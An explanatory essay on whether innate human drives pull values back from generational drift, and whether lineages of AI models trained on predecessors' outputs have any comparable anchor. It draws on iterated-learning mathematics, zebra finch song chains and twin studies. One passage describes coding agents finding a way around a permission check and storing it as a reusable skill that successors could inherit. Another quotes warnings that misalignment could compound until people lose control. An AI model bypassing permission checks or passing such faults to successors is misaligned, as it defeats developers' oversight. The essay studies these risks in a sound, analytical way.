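# Innate human drives as an anchor for values, and whether AI lineages have one

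## The claim that people have an anchor and AI successors do not

Each human generation gets its values partly from the beliefs that parents, teachers and neighbours pass on, and partly from innate drives, which are motives that develop without teaching, such as hunger or concern for someone in distress. Value drift occurs when a lineage's values change over generations in ways that earlier generations did not intend or would not endorse. The idea now also applies to AI, because developers increasingly use one model to help make the next. A series of models built this way is an AI lineage, and each new model in it is a successor.

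A child whose elders teach that the weak deserve what they get may learn the doctrine by heart and still feel pity when a neighbour is in pain, and resentment at being treated harshly. Nobody taught the child either feeling. A language model that learned to behave by copying the answers of an older model with a similar flaw may have only what the older model gave it, and would then have nothing else to correct the flaw.

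The general argument behind this contrast has five steps:

1. Human values come partly from inborn motives.
2. These motives do not pass through the previous generation's teaching.
3. So they correct errors of teaching.
4. An AI successor's values come wholly from data and training.
5. So errors in an AI lineage accumulate.

The conclusion is a comparison between people and AI lineages, and either half could be wrong on its own. Inborn drives might stabilize human values less than claimed, or AI lineages might have a stabilizing influence that the argument leaves out.

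### How inborn motives could correct bad teaching

Few people would deny that some human motives are inborn, but how much is inborn is less settled. The review *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, which discusses a book by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, notes that a very slight bias may be enough to start a child's social learning. This bias is a strong reward for attending to the rough geometry of a face and to intentional movement. If newborns start with little else, upbringing builds much of what later looks like natural pity, and a bad upbringing could build it badly. The most relevant evidence is the behaviour of infants too young to have learned a doctrine, and the motives found in every known society. Twin studies are less direct evidence because they measure what makes people differ, so they would not detect a motive that everyone had in equal strength.

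Genes come from the previous generation just as lessons do, so the claim that these motives bypass teaching depends on the two being passed on separately. A parent who converts to a cruel creed changes what the child is taught but not the child's genes. Adoption is the natural way to test the claim, since an adopted child gets genes from one set of parents and lessons from another.

Even a motive that is inborn and independent of teaching might be too weak to correct anything. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed one way the correction could work. He treats the brain as a learning machine with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so steers what the machine learns. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a part that starts out random and learns during life (the cortex, the amygdala and some other areas) and a part that the genes specify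 in detail (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). The innate drives are in the second part. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* defines a desire, by contrast, as a learned idea, such as world peace or a nap, that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. This matters for value drift because the brain unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

On this theory, the child who is taught that the neighbour's pain is fine still feels a jolt of displeasure each time the neighbour cries out, and that displeasure works against the lesson. The same would happen with the child's own children, because their reward function comes from their genes and not from the lesson. This would be the kind of correction the argument needs, but Byrnes presents the brain circuit behind it as a hypothesis.

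The same theory also gives a reason to doubt the anchor, because one innate drive makes people want the approval of those they like or admire. This drive rewards children for adopting whatever their elders praise. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that it does not particularly push people to keep their current desires. If a person's friends and idols would admire a change of values, the person tends to want the change. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* likewise lists mimicry among the human instincts. Some innate drives therefore help bad teaching take hold, and only observation can settle the net effect. The best evidence would come from communities that taught against common motives for several generations, long enough for the teaching to wear off if it was going to.

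### A starting point, a pull or a limit

"Anchor" can mean a fixed starting point. Every learner starts from the same point, but enough teaching can give it any values, and nothing returns it to where it started.

An anchor can also mean a pull that continues after teaching begins. For example, a person who learns to honour fasting will still get hungry.

An anchor can also mean a limit that values cannot cross. For example, no society can teach its members to do without sleep. But such a limit does not affect how values change well inside it.

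A fixed starting point, a pull and a limit have different effects over many generations. Suppose every generation makes a small random error in teaching its children. If only the founders had the fixed starting point, the errors add up and values can end up anywhere. With a pull, each generation undoes some of the error it inherited, so values stay near a point. With only a limit, values drift freely until they reach it, and they may then stay there for good. However, a starting point that every generation receives afresh can act like a pull, because learners fall back on it when their elders teach too little to settle a question. In mathematical models of such chains, the outcome depends largely on how much each learner hears from the one before.

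The five-step argument requires a pull, because a limit would leave most errors uncorrected. So "anchor" without a qualifier means an influence that draws each generation's values back toward a fixed point and does not pass through the previous generation. Finding a value in every society on record does not establish such a pull, because a limit would explain the finding equally well. Telling the two apart requires finding a society that moved away from the value and checking whether it came back.

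### How a language model gets its values

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers begin by setting the weights at random. At that stage the model outputs gibberish and has no values, good or bad.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, has the model predict each next word in a vast body of text. A learning algorithm strengthens the connections that produced a prediction if it was close to the real continuation, and weakens them otherwise. People wrote most of this text, at least in the simplest case, so the model learns to continue a passage as a person might, including by making moral judgements. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that human imitation is different because people copy others because they want to. Someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding is more likely to try it, while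 someone who sees a despised acquaintance do it is less likely to. A model in pretraining has no such filter, so it learns to do whatever it observes in the text.

Post-training then shapes the model's conduct and character. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or grade the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In other methods, a second model grades the answers, or the training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Byrnes thinks post-training mostly strengthens some of the patterns already learned in pretraining relative to others. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, the chance that a model gets a hard proof right is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback and 30% after training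 on checkable answers. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the roughly 49 powers of ten by which the chance improves. The example concerns ability, not values, and Byrnes allows that the picture would change if reinforcement learning grew large enough.

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The older model, called the teacher, answers a large number of prompts, and the new model, called the student, is trained to give similar answers. In some versions the student also learns to match the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which carries more information than the chosen word alone. A model can also be its own teacher, by answering with helpful instructions in its prompt and then learning to answer the same way without them. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs. Often, however, the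 student has already been pretrained on human text, which gives it a source of values besides the teacher.

This exposes a gap between the fourth and fifth steps of the argument. An AI successor's values can come wholly from data and training without any error accumulating, provided that the data, such as a library of human writing, did not come from its predecessor. The fifth step therefore needs the added premise that the data and training themselves descend from the previous model. That is true of a student model whose only source is its predecessor, but much less true of a model whose developers go back to human text each time.

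The philosopher and systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defends something close to the fourth step. He argues that living things must maintain themselves or die, and that natural selection has given them internal responses that anticipate what will help or harm their survival. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Language models don't have to maintain themselves and didn't evolve such responses. In his terms, they have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", so they lack the bodily machinery that makes biological values persist. Yet Heylighen also holds that models absorb human values from human text. Whether values learned this way can serve the same function as innate ones is disputed. Byrnes observes in *6 reasons* that language models behave to some extent as if they had the human drive for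 approval, because they have imitated people who do have it. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more capable, and Byrnes declines to take a side.

To get evidence on the fourth step, researchers would have to trace where a model's behavior came from: who wrote its training text, who graded its answers, and what each stage of training changed. For the fifth, they would need chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and would have to measure the values of every model in the chain.

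Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe what it would take for an error to enter a lineage. If two coding agents both find a way around a permission check, one might use it once and keep no record. The other might save the trick as a reusable skill, get a high score for finishing its task and keep using it. If a later model trains on the records of that work, the trick can pass to it, but it can also be stopped if whoever selects the training material checks for permission violations. So the fifth step assumes that nobody catches the error, which makes it partly a claim about developers. Gong and colleagues also warn that the same fault in several descendants does not prove that they inherited it, because all of them might have picked it up from a shared cause.

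### Why the question has become more pressing

Human judgement enters every generation of an AI lineage as long as people write the training text, grade the answers and choose the methods. The human share of this work is shrinking. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September, the company was saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that some model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

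These figures measure labour, and only some kinds of labour could transmit values. A model that writes code to speed up training passes on little of its character. One that writes training text or grades answers could pass on its values directly, and one that decides which experiments to run could do so indirectly, in ways that would be harder to trace. Anthropic says that full self-improvement has not arrived, that it is not inevitable, and that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals. It also treats the fifth step as a real possibility, in which the rare misalignment in present models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It allows that well-aligned models in the same scenario could instead find solutions that people have missed. Which outcome occurs depends a good deal on whether anything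 pulls a lineage's values back when they drift.

### Whether the anchor holds a good place

Suppose that inborn motives do pull human values back. It is a separate question whether they pull toward anything worth returning to.

Byrnes's account also gives reasons for caution. The circuit he proposes for compassion has a setting for friend or enemy, and when it switches to enemy, the other person's suffering seems good. Even toward friends, sympathy makes suffering unpleasant to watch, and people can escape that feeling by helping, by looking away, or by coming to see the sufferer as unimportant or not quite a person. So the child in the opening example might be born with both a motive for pity and a way of switching it off, and a harsh doctrine could work by teaching the child to see someone as an enemy. Heylighen traces competition for rank, and with it much of the history of war and conspiracy,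 to the same natural selection that gave people their other values. He considers it good news that language models lack such drives.

Evolutionary debunking arguments raise a more general philosophical doubt. They use the evolutionary origins of our values to question whether we have good reason to trust them. On this view, selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and it would be a coincidence if that were also what is right. Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values. An AI system that found the arguments convincing might make those revisions. Someone who accepts them will see less value in an anchor that keeps values near where evolution left them, even if it holds firmly.

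The pull of innate drives also works against changes in values whether they are for the better or for the worse. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or block legitimate ones. If inborn partiality toward one's own group weakens a cruel doctrine about one's own children, it may also weaken a humane doctrine about strangers. Value drift covers only changes that earlier generations did not intend or would not endorse, but an anchor resists any departure from its fixed point, endorsed or not.

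## How a chain of learners drifts or returns

Whether copying errors add up or fade away depends on how strongly each generation's inborn motives work against what it inherits. A one-line equation makes the difference plain. Let a single number stand for a generation's values on some matter, such as how much weight people give to a stranger's suffering:

next value = (1 − *a*) × current value + *a* × *g* + noise

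Here *g* is the point that inborn motives favour and *a* is the strength of their pull. If *a* is 0, each generation copies the last, and if *a* is 1, it goes straight to *g* and ignores its elders. The noise is a random copying error that differs each time.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the pull is 0.2. Each generation then undoes a fifth of the departure from *g* it inherits, so a departure of 10 shrinks to 8, then 6.4, then about 5.1. Each generation also adds new errors, and the two effects balance when the spread around *g* reaches a standard deviation of about 1.67. The spread stays there however long the lineage runs. With no pull, it grows as the square root of the number of generations and reaches 10 after 100 generations.

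Errors can also lean in one direction, perhaps because the rulers of every generation gain from a slightly harsher doctrine. Under a steady push of 0.1 per generation, a lineage without an anchor moves 10 units in 100 generations and keeps moving. An anchored lineage also drifts, but it stops 0.5 from *g*, where the pull back (0.2 × 0.5) equals the push.

The strength of the pull matters more for a steady push than for random error. Lowering *a* from 0.2 to 0.02 triples the random spread, to about 5, but multiplies the displacement under the steady push by ten, also to 5. A departure then takes 34 generations (around nine centuries for people) to halve, instead of three. A weak anchor can therefore limit drift fairly well when teachers make honest mistakes, but poorly when they all have the same bias.

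The equation doesn't explain where *a* and *g* come from. AI developers sometimes impose a pull by penalizing a model for moving away from a fixed reference model. In people, the pull would have to come from the way they learn.

### A chain that ends at its learners' prior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the behaviour of the one before. The learners follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible belief before seeing any data. It then observes the previous learner's behaviour and combines the prior with how well each belief explains that behaviour. This gives a new set of probabilities, called the posterior. The learner picks a belief at random in proportion to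 the posterior, so it adopts a belief it is 70% confident in 70% of the time. Its own behaviour then becomes the data for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of finding a given belief far down such a chain equals that belief's prior probability, whatever the first teacher believed. They wrote about languages, but the proof does not require the beliefs to be about language.

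In a simple example, learners choose between two doctrines, A and B, and their prior gives A a probability of 0.8. Each learner sees one act by the teacher, which indicates the teacher's doctrine correctly 90% of the time, and then adopts each doctrine with probability equal to their confidence in it. After an act that looks like A, the learner weighs 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for A against 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for B, and becomes 97.3% confident in A. After an act that looks like B, the weights are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for A and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for B, and confidence in A falls to 30.8%. If the teacher holds B, the learner sees a B-like act 90% of the time, and so adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973, or about 0.37.

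If the first teacher holds B, the probability of A therefore rises through 0.37, 0.57, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.77 toward 0.80. If the first teacher holds A, the probability falls toward 0.80. In both cases the gap to 0.80 is multiplied by about 0.53 each generation, so on average this chain behaves like the drift equation with *a* = 0.47.

These figures are averages over many chains. A single chain keeps switching between the two doctrines, staying at A for about 11 generations at a time and at B for just under 3. In the long run, it spends a fifth of its time at B, the less favoured doctrine.

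This happens because the first teacher's belief enters the chain only once, while every new learner applies the prior again. The prior is also the only mixture of beliefs that stays the same from one generation to the next. If 80% of teachers hold A, as in the prior, then 0.8 × 0.906 of the pupils adopt A from teachers who hold A and 0.2 × 0.374 adopt it from teachers who hold B, which again adds up to 80%.

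Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied the same reasoning to quantities such as lengths, which yields the drift equation. The inborn point *g* is the average of the prior. The pull *a* is the variance of the noise in what the learner sees, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the prior. The pull is therefore strong when learners have firm expectations and the teaching is unclear. A pull of 0.2 means the prior's variance is four times that of the noise.

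The theorem assumes that all the learners have the same prior, know how reliable a teacher's acts are, and each learn from a single predecessor. The chain must also be able to get from any belief to any other. If every act revealed the teacher's doctrine perfectly, a chain that began at B would stay at B forever, and the prior would have no effect.

### How much teaching it takes to hold a doctrine in place

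Perfect teaching is an extreme case, but ordinary teaching can come close to it. The table uses the same example of doctrines A and B and varies only the number of acts each pupil sees.

| Acts each pupil sees | Chance that a B teacher's pupil adopts A | Generations for the gap from 0.80 to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 17 |
| 10 | 0.19% | about 290 |

The chain still ends at 0.80 in every row, but 290 human generations is more than seven thousand years. A child sees a parent do far more than ten things, but one parent's acts are not independent evidence, so the chain would return faster than the raw count suggests, though nobody knows by how much. The theorem alone therefore gives little reason to expect a thoroughly taught doctrine to wear off within a few centuries.

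*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews simulations of language evolution in which a random language, passed from learner to learner, gradually becomes one whose phrases get their meaning from their parts, which makes it easier to learn. Up to a limit, this happens faster when each learner hears less of the language.

How long an ancestor's influence lasts also depends on how much people pass on. *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor* models a language as a set of *n* yes-or-no settings and finds that the ancestor's influence takes on the order of *n* log *n* generations to disappear. By that rule, the influence would last about twenty times as long in a creed with a hundred separate points as in a creed with ten.

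A prior has a fixed weight, so enough lessons can outweigh it. On Byrnes's account, though, an innate drive keeps producing new signals throughout life, which makes it more like a stream of evidence that arrives alongside the lessons. If the signals keep pace with the teaching, more teaching won't necessarily outweigh them, and the table would understate how fast people return. Much depends on whether the teaching can also stop the signals.

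### Where the theorem fails

Learners might adopt the most likely belief instead of picking one at random from the posterior. In the example with one act per pupil, such a learner adopts whichever belief the act suggests, because a B-like act lowers the probability of A to 31%. The act misleads the pupil one time in ten whether the teacher holds A or B, so the chain settles at 50% A and 50% B, and the prior of 0.8 has no influence. If the prior for A is above 0.9, A remains more likely than B even after a B-like act, so the first pupil and every later one adopt A.

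In less extreme cases, the chain exaggerates the prior. Suppose A and B call for the same act in half of all situations, where the pupil learns nothing and falls back on the belief with the higher prior. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, A then prevails 92% of the time, whether its prior is 0.55 or 0.85. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, got both outcomes from one set of learners with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three beliefs. When each learner saw one piece of data, the chain spent a third of its time at each belief. With two pieces, the shares were 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03. Which kind of learner people are is an open question. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in experiments often choose options in proportion to their probabilities, which favours their assumption.

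The theorem's prediction can fail when learners have more than one teacher, as children surely do. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modelled a very large population with two languages. Learners had a prior of 0.6 for one language and each heard three utterances, with a 5% error rate. When each learner heard a single teacher, the share speaking the favoured language settled at 60%, as predicted. When the three utterances could come from different people, one language took over almost completely. The favoured language reached 98% from an even start, but if fewer than about 45% of people spoke it at the outset, the other language became dominant and stayed so.

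The cause is a kind of conformism. A learner who hears two utterances from one language and one from another, and assumes they all come from a single source, treats them as evidence of 19 to 1 for the first language rather than 2 to 1, so majorities grow. In the case of values, a doctrine that goes against people's inborn leanings could last indefinitely once enough of a community held it, though it would fade in a line of single teachers and pupils. Smith adds that the original result might return if learners realised that their teachers could disagree.

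Learners also differ from one another. Ferdinand and Zuidema found that a mixed group of learners who sample from the posterior ends at the average of where each type would have ended alone. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a paper that models language change in social networks, cites work by Navarro and colleagues in which learners with stronger biases had more influence on the outcome. If the same happened with values, a minority with unusually strong drives could determine which values a whole community returned to. Smith's 2025 encyclopedia entry, *Iterated Learning*, still lists the effect of mixed biases as an open question and says that chains match the prior exactly only in some restricted cases.

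Finally, learners learn from the world as well as from their teachers. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, showed that if some beliefs fit the events people encounter better than other beliefs do, the chain ends at a compromise between the prior and those events. They tested this with made-up words for 36 squares that varied in size and shade. Each person learned the words from the previous person's answers, in chains of 20 people. The words came to divide the squares by size when the squares fell into two clear size groups, and by shade when they fell into a light group and a dark group. There were only two chains in each condition, but all four came out as predicted.

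In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), each simulated learner hears from its predecessor and also draws its own sample from the true state of affairs. The chain learned faster when each learner drew two samples instead of one. In one case, a very poor channel between learners helped somewhat, because it drew their beliefs toward an even split among the options and the truth happened to lie near that split.

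### Chains of people

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theorem to language models that learn from one another's output. It cites a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues as confirmation of the theorem in people. The experimenters arranged 288 students in 32 "families" of nine generations. Each student saw a horizontal bar and had to set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule. The student did 50 trials with correction, then took a test without it. The experimenters used the test answers, without the student's knowledge, to teach the next student in the family.

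The first student in each family learned one of four rules. In eight families the vertical bar grew with the horizontal one, in eight it shrank as the horizontal one grew, in eight it followed a U-shaped curve, and in eight the pairs were random. Earlier research had established that people's first guess in such tasks is a rising straight line, and that they learn that rule with the least training. The experimenters therefore knew the likely prior in advance, so they could test a prediction instead of explaining the results afterwards. In 28 of the 32 families the rule became a rising line within a few generations, including families that began with random pairs. Three families settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth generation. A few falling lines would be expected if the prior gave that rule a small probability, although nine generations are too few to measure the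 final proportions.

The experiment supports the theorem under favorable conditions, where each pupil has one teacher and few lessons, and no one cares about the rule being taught. People learn a moral doctrine from many teachers, through years of repetition and with penalties for dissent. According to the theory, each of these should slow or block the return.

A chain's return to a prior doesn't show whether that prior is inborn. Xu and Griffiths ran chains in which people saw a fish on a screen and reproduced its width from memory. One group first trained on fish that averaged 3.66 cm wide, and another on fish that averaged 4.72 cm. Both chains began with the same widths, averaging 4.2 cm, but after 18 people the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm, respectively. At most five rounds of training, each of 80 trials, had changed the width to which the chains returned. Both chains also ended below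 their training averages, probably because participants had expectations about fish from ordinary life.

Griffiths and Kalish warn against reading the prior as a set of innate constraints. It covers everything that makes one belief easier to adopt than another, including the limits of memory and what the learner has learned about other subjects. Only the part of the prior that does not come from the previous generation can serve as an anchor. If children get their expectations about right and wrong from their elders' stories, the point the chain returns to is itself passed down and can drift along with everything else.

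### Chains of finches

With birds, experimenters can control upbringing completely. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating adult males. A male that grows up without hearing one develops an abnormal song, with long monotonous notes, stuttering and an irregular rhythm. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009), Fehér, Wang and colleagues used such isolated birds as the first tutors in a chain. They put 13 young males, one at a time, in soundproof chambers with an unrelated isolated tutor. Some of these pupils then tutored unrelated pupils of their own, and the longest chains ran for five generations.

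The pupils copied their tutors' syllables but changed them, nearly always toward normal song. Of the 13 pupils, 12 sang closer to the normal type than their tutors did on at least one of three time scales, and 10 did so on all three. On a score for the fine acoustic texture of the song, isolated birds averaged 1.3 and normal birds −0.4. First-generation pupils averaged 0.3 and later generations 0.03, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from normal. There were only eight later-generation birds, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Later generations still differed from normal birds in how long a sound stays the same, and their rhythm had moved less than half the way to normal. Overall, the songs returned most of the way within three or four generations, with some features returning faster than others.

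Fehér and colleagues also started a small colony with one isolated male and three females. His descendants' songs moved in the same direction, even though the young birds could also hear siblings and females. Because they had only one colony, the researchers could judge this result only by eye.

They describe the process with the equation at the start of this section. Across pupils, the slope relating a pupil's score to the tutor's was 0.86, which corresponds to a pull of 0.14. The data ruled out a slope of 1, which would have meant unbiased copying and endless drift. The equation fits only loosely, though. By group averages, the first generation closed well over half of the gap in acoustic texture, much more than the predicted 14%. Part of the mismatch may be that the average for isolated birds covers 17 birds, only some of which taught.

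The pupils copied syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds almost exactly, which is about the range found in normal song. They shortened longer syllables, so that one of 367 milliseconds became 243 in the pupil's song. The birds' inborn bias thus draws songs back into a range rather than toward a single point, and leaves them free to vary inside it. This would explain why separate populations of the same species have their own dialects. If human motives work like this, they would correct extreme doctrines but do little about the differences between moderate ones.

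A finch raised in isolation sings an untaught song, and normal song appears only after several rounds in which birds with the same biases learn from each other. So an untaught individual doesn't show where a lineage will return. The same could be true of people, in which case the way very young children spontaneously behave would be an imperfect guide to where human values settle.

The pull may also vary with the tutor's song. *Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches* (Tchernichovski, Eisenberg-Edidin and Jarvis, 2021) analysed 160 pairs of tutors and pupils in a large colony. Some families copied accurately for generations and others copied poorly. Genes did not account for this, since foster pupils copied as well or as badly as the tutors' own offspring. Pupils improvised more when their tutor's song had little variety, so a constant *a* is a simplification even for finches.

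### What the prior contains

Finches return to normal song because natural selection gave each new bird biases toward that song, while the students returned to a rising line because people expect two related quantities to rise together. Neither the proof nor the experiments give any reason to think that a chain returns to what is true or good. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) predicts that a chain whose learners see only their predecessor's output drifts toward what they already expect and "away from the evidence".

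The mathematics also implies that errors in an AI lineage need not accumulate. Any learner has a prior in this broad sense, because generalising from examples requires some expectations. A lineage of AI models that copied one another imperfectly would therefore also be pulled towards its learners' expectations, and would wander without limit only if the copying had no bias at all. Lineages differ in what their learners expect before their predecessors teach them anything, where those expectations came from, and how much teaching opposes them.

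## What twin and adoption studies found about moral and political attitudes

Children tend to resemble their parents in their politics and morals, but parents pass on genes as well as lessons. A strict father's daughter may be strict because of how she was raised or because she inherited a temperament that draws her to firm rules. Psychologists long favoured the first explanation. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, trace it to Erich Fromm, Theodor Adorno and others, who held that harsh parenting produces adults who want strong leaders and severe punishments. Much of the evidence came from comparing parents with their biological children, which can't separate teaching from inheritance. Studies of twins and adoptees can, though only under assumptions that geneticists still argue about.

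### How twins separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home at the same time. So if identical twins agree more than fraternal twins do, the obvious explanation is their greater genetic similarity.

The twin method turns this into arithmetic. It starts with two correlations, rMZ for identical (monozygotic) pairs and rDZ for fraternal (dizygotic) pairs. A correlation of 0 means that twins are no more alike than strangers, and 1 means that one twin's score predicts the other's perfectly. Two things can make twins alike: their genes and their shared environment, which covers everything else that makes people raised together similar. Identical twins get the full effect of both, while fraternal twins get half the genetic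 effect and all of the environmental one:

rMZ = heritability + shared environment

rDZ = ½ × heritability + shared environment

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half the heritability, which gives the two standard formulas:

heritability = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

shared environment = 2rDZ − rMZ

The remainder, 1 − rMZ, comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. All three figures describe differences between people, so high heritability does not by itself show that an anchor exists.

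*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) quotes correlations from a 2016 German twin study for two well-studied attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, obedience and convention. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. The study combined the twins' own answers with answers from people who knew them, and corrected for measurement error.

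| | rMZ | rDZ | Heritability | Shared environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Social dominance | 0.66 | 0.62 | 8% | 58% | 34% |

These estimates attribute most of the differences in authoritarianism to genes, and almost none of those in social dominance, but the formula doubles any error in the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If the fraternal correlation for social dominance had been 0.52, heritability would have been 28% and shared environment 38%. Kandler and colleagues' review of other studies puts social dominance at about 30% genetic and 10% shared environment on average. For authoritarianism, the usual ranges are 30–50% genetic and 10–30% shared environment.

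A poor questionnaire also makes genes and families look weaker than they are and enlarges the remainder. If only 60% of the variation in authoritarianism scores reflected real differences between people, the two correlations would shrink to 0.53 and 0.36, and the estimates for genes and families would shrink to 34% and 19%.

Couples also choose each other partly for their attitudes, which violates an assumption of the formulas. In the 2016 study, the twins' parents correlated at 0.45 on authoritarianism and 0.42 on social dominance. If some of that likeness is genetic, children get similar genes from both parents, and fraternal twins share more than half of the genes that matter, while identical twins still share all of them. The gap between the two kinds of twins then narrows, and the formulas underestimate heritability and overestimate the shared environment.

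If fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant genes, the gap of 0.28 for authoritarianism represents 40% of the heritability instead of half. That raises heritability to 70% and cuts the contribution of the shared environment to 18%. In an extreme case, like-minded people have paired up for many generations, and genes explain all of the 0.88 correlation between identical twins. Fraternal twins would then share about 70% of the relevant genes and correlate at 0.61, almost exactly the figure observed. The same two correlations are therefore consistent with the shared environment explaining a third of the differences in authoritarianism or none of them. The correction is tiny for social dominance because genes hardly affect it, so like-minded spouses have few of the relevant genes in common.

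Twin data alone cannot show which of these is right, so some researchers also survey the twins' parents. When the 2016 team did this, their estimates of the shared environment's influence fell for both attitudes. The remaining influence was mostly specific to the twins' own generation, which suggests it came more from friends than from parents.

### Political attitudes

The political scientist Peter Hatemi and colleagues published the largest of these twin analyses in 2014, pooling nine studies of more than 12,000 pairs of twins over four decades. The twins came from Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States, according to the news site ScienceNordic. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) gives the weighted averages: 40% of the differences in attitudes were associated with genes, 18% with the shared environment and 42% with everything else.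 Genetic influence appeared in every country and decade, and with every measure except a question that used the phrase "Left–Right". Perhaps people have to learn what that label means, and learn different meanings in different places.

Many such studies give people a list of short phrases, such as "death penalty", "school prayer" and "censorship", and have them answer each with yes, no or a question mark. Schwabe and colleagues point out that a question mark can mean indecision, indifference or not knowing what the phrase refers to, which makes the scores imprecise. Older studies that used versions of the list still found a good deal of genetic influence. In a large survey of twins and their relatives in Virginia, heritability was 65% for men and 45% for women.

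A Minnesota study of twins who grew up apart estimated the heritability of conservatism at 56%. Twins raised in different homes can't have got their views from the same parents, so their correlation is a direct estimate of heritability. That estimate still includes any effect of sharing a womb or of being adopted into similar families.

Hatemi's team also searched people's DNA for variants linked to ideology, and none passed the usual statistical threshold. This would be expected if thousands of variants each had a tiny effect. Schwabe and colleagues add that the mixture of questionnaires may have hidden some variants.

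Growing up together seems to make people's opinions more alike, but not their personalities, which are only as similar as their genes would predict. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of heritability research, reports that twin researchers found "no trace" of a shared environment in traits such as extraversion. This contrast is some evidence that families, schools or neighbourhoods teach values.

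### Moral judgements

Evidence on moral judgement itself is thinner. Much of it concerns moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. According to the theory, moral judgement develops from several inborn concerns, including harm, fairness, group loyalty, respect for authority, and sanctity. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested Australian twins twice, about two years apart. They found little evidence that these concerns were heritable, and people's scores changed a lot between tests.

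Haidt (2016), in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, replied that Smith's team had barely measured the concerns in the first round, because it used only two questions for each. In data from 28,596 people, he found that those questions had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the six per concern that he recommended. Smith's team had defended the short version by showing that it correlated at between 0.73 and 0.88 with a longer one. But the longer version included the same questions, and Haidt got a correlation of 0.74 when he ran the same comparison with random digits.

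Haidt's criticism of the measure is convincing. With a reliability of 0.53, a true heritability of 40% would look like 21%, which is much harder to tell from zero. Still, he was defending his own theory, and a failed measurement is not evidence that the trait is heritable. Because the second round used a better questionnaire, he says that "little" can be concluded about heritability but "nothing" about stability.

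Later studies gave him more support. Zakharin and Bates (2022) ran two twin studies with a combined sample of 2,020 and found significant heritability for the moral foundations and for two broader groups of concerns, those about the treatment of individuals and those that bind groups together. Smith's side of the dispute had by then turned to moral dilemmas, which ask, for example, whether it is right to harm one person to save several. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) reported consistent and significant heritability on this kind of test. A more recent twin study by Timothy Bates suggests that genes also affect whether people lean toward utilitarian or Kantian ethics (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*).

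Concern for others matters most to the argument about anchors. Kleppesto and colleagues note that earlier genetic studies generally found altruism to be substantially heritable, and more so with age. But altruism is hard to measure too. Their own scale, which asks how often people have done things like donating blood or giving money to a stranger, had a reliability of only 0.42. It also measures deeds, which depend on means and opportunity as well as concern.

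### What happens when children leave home

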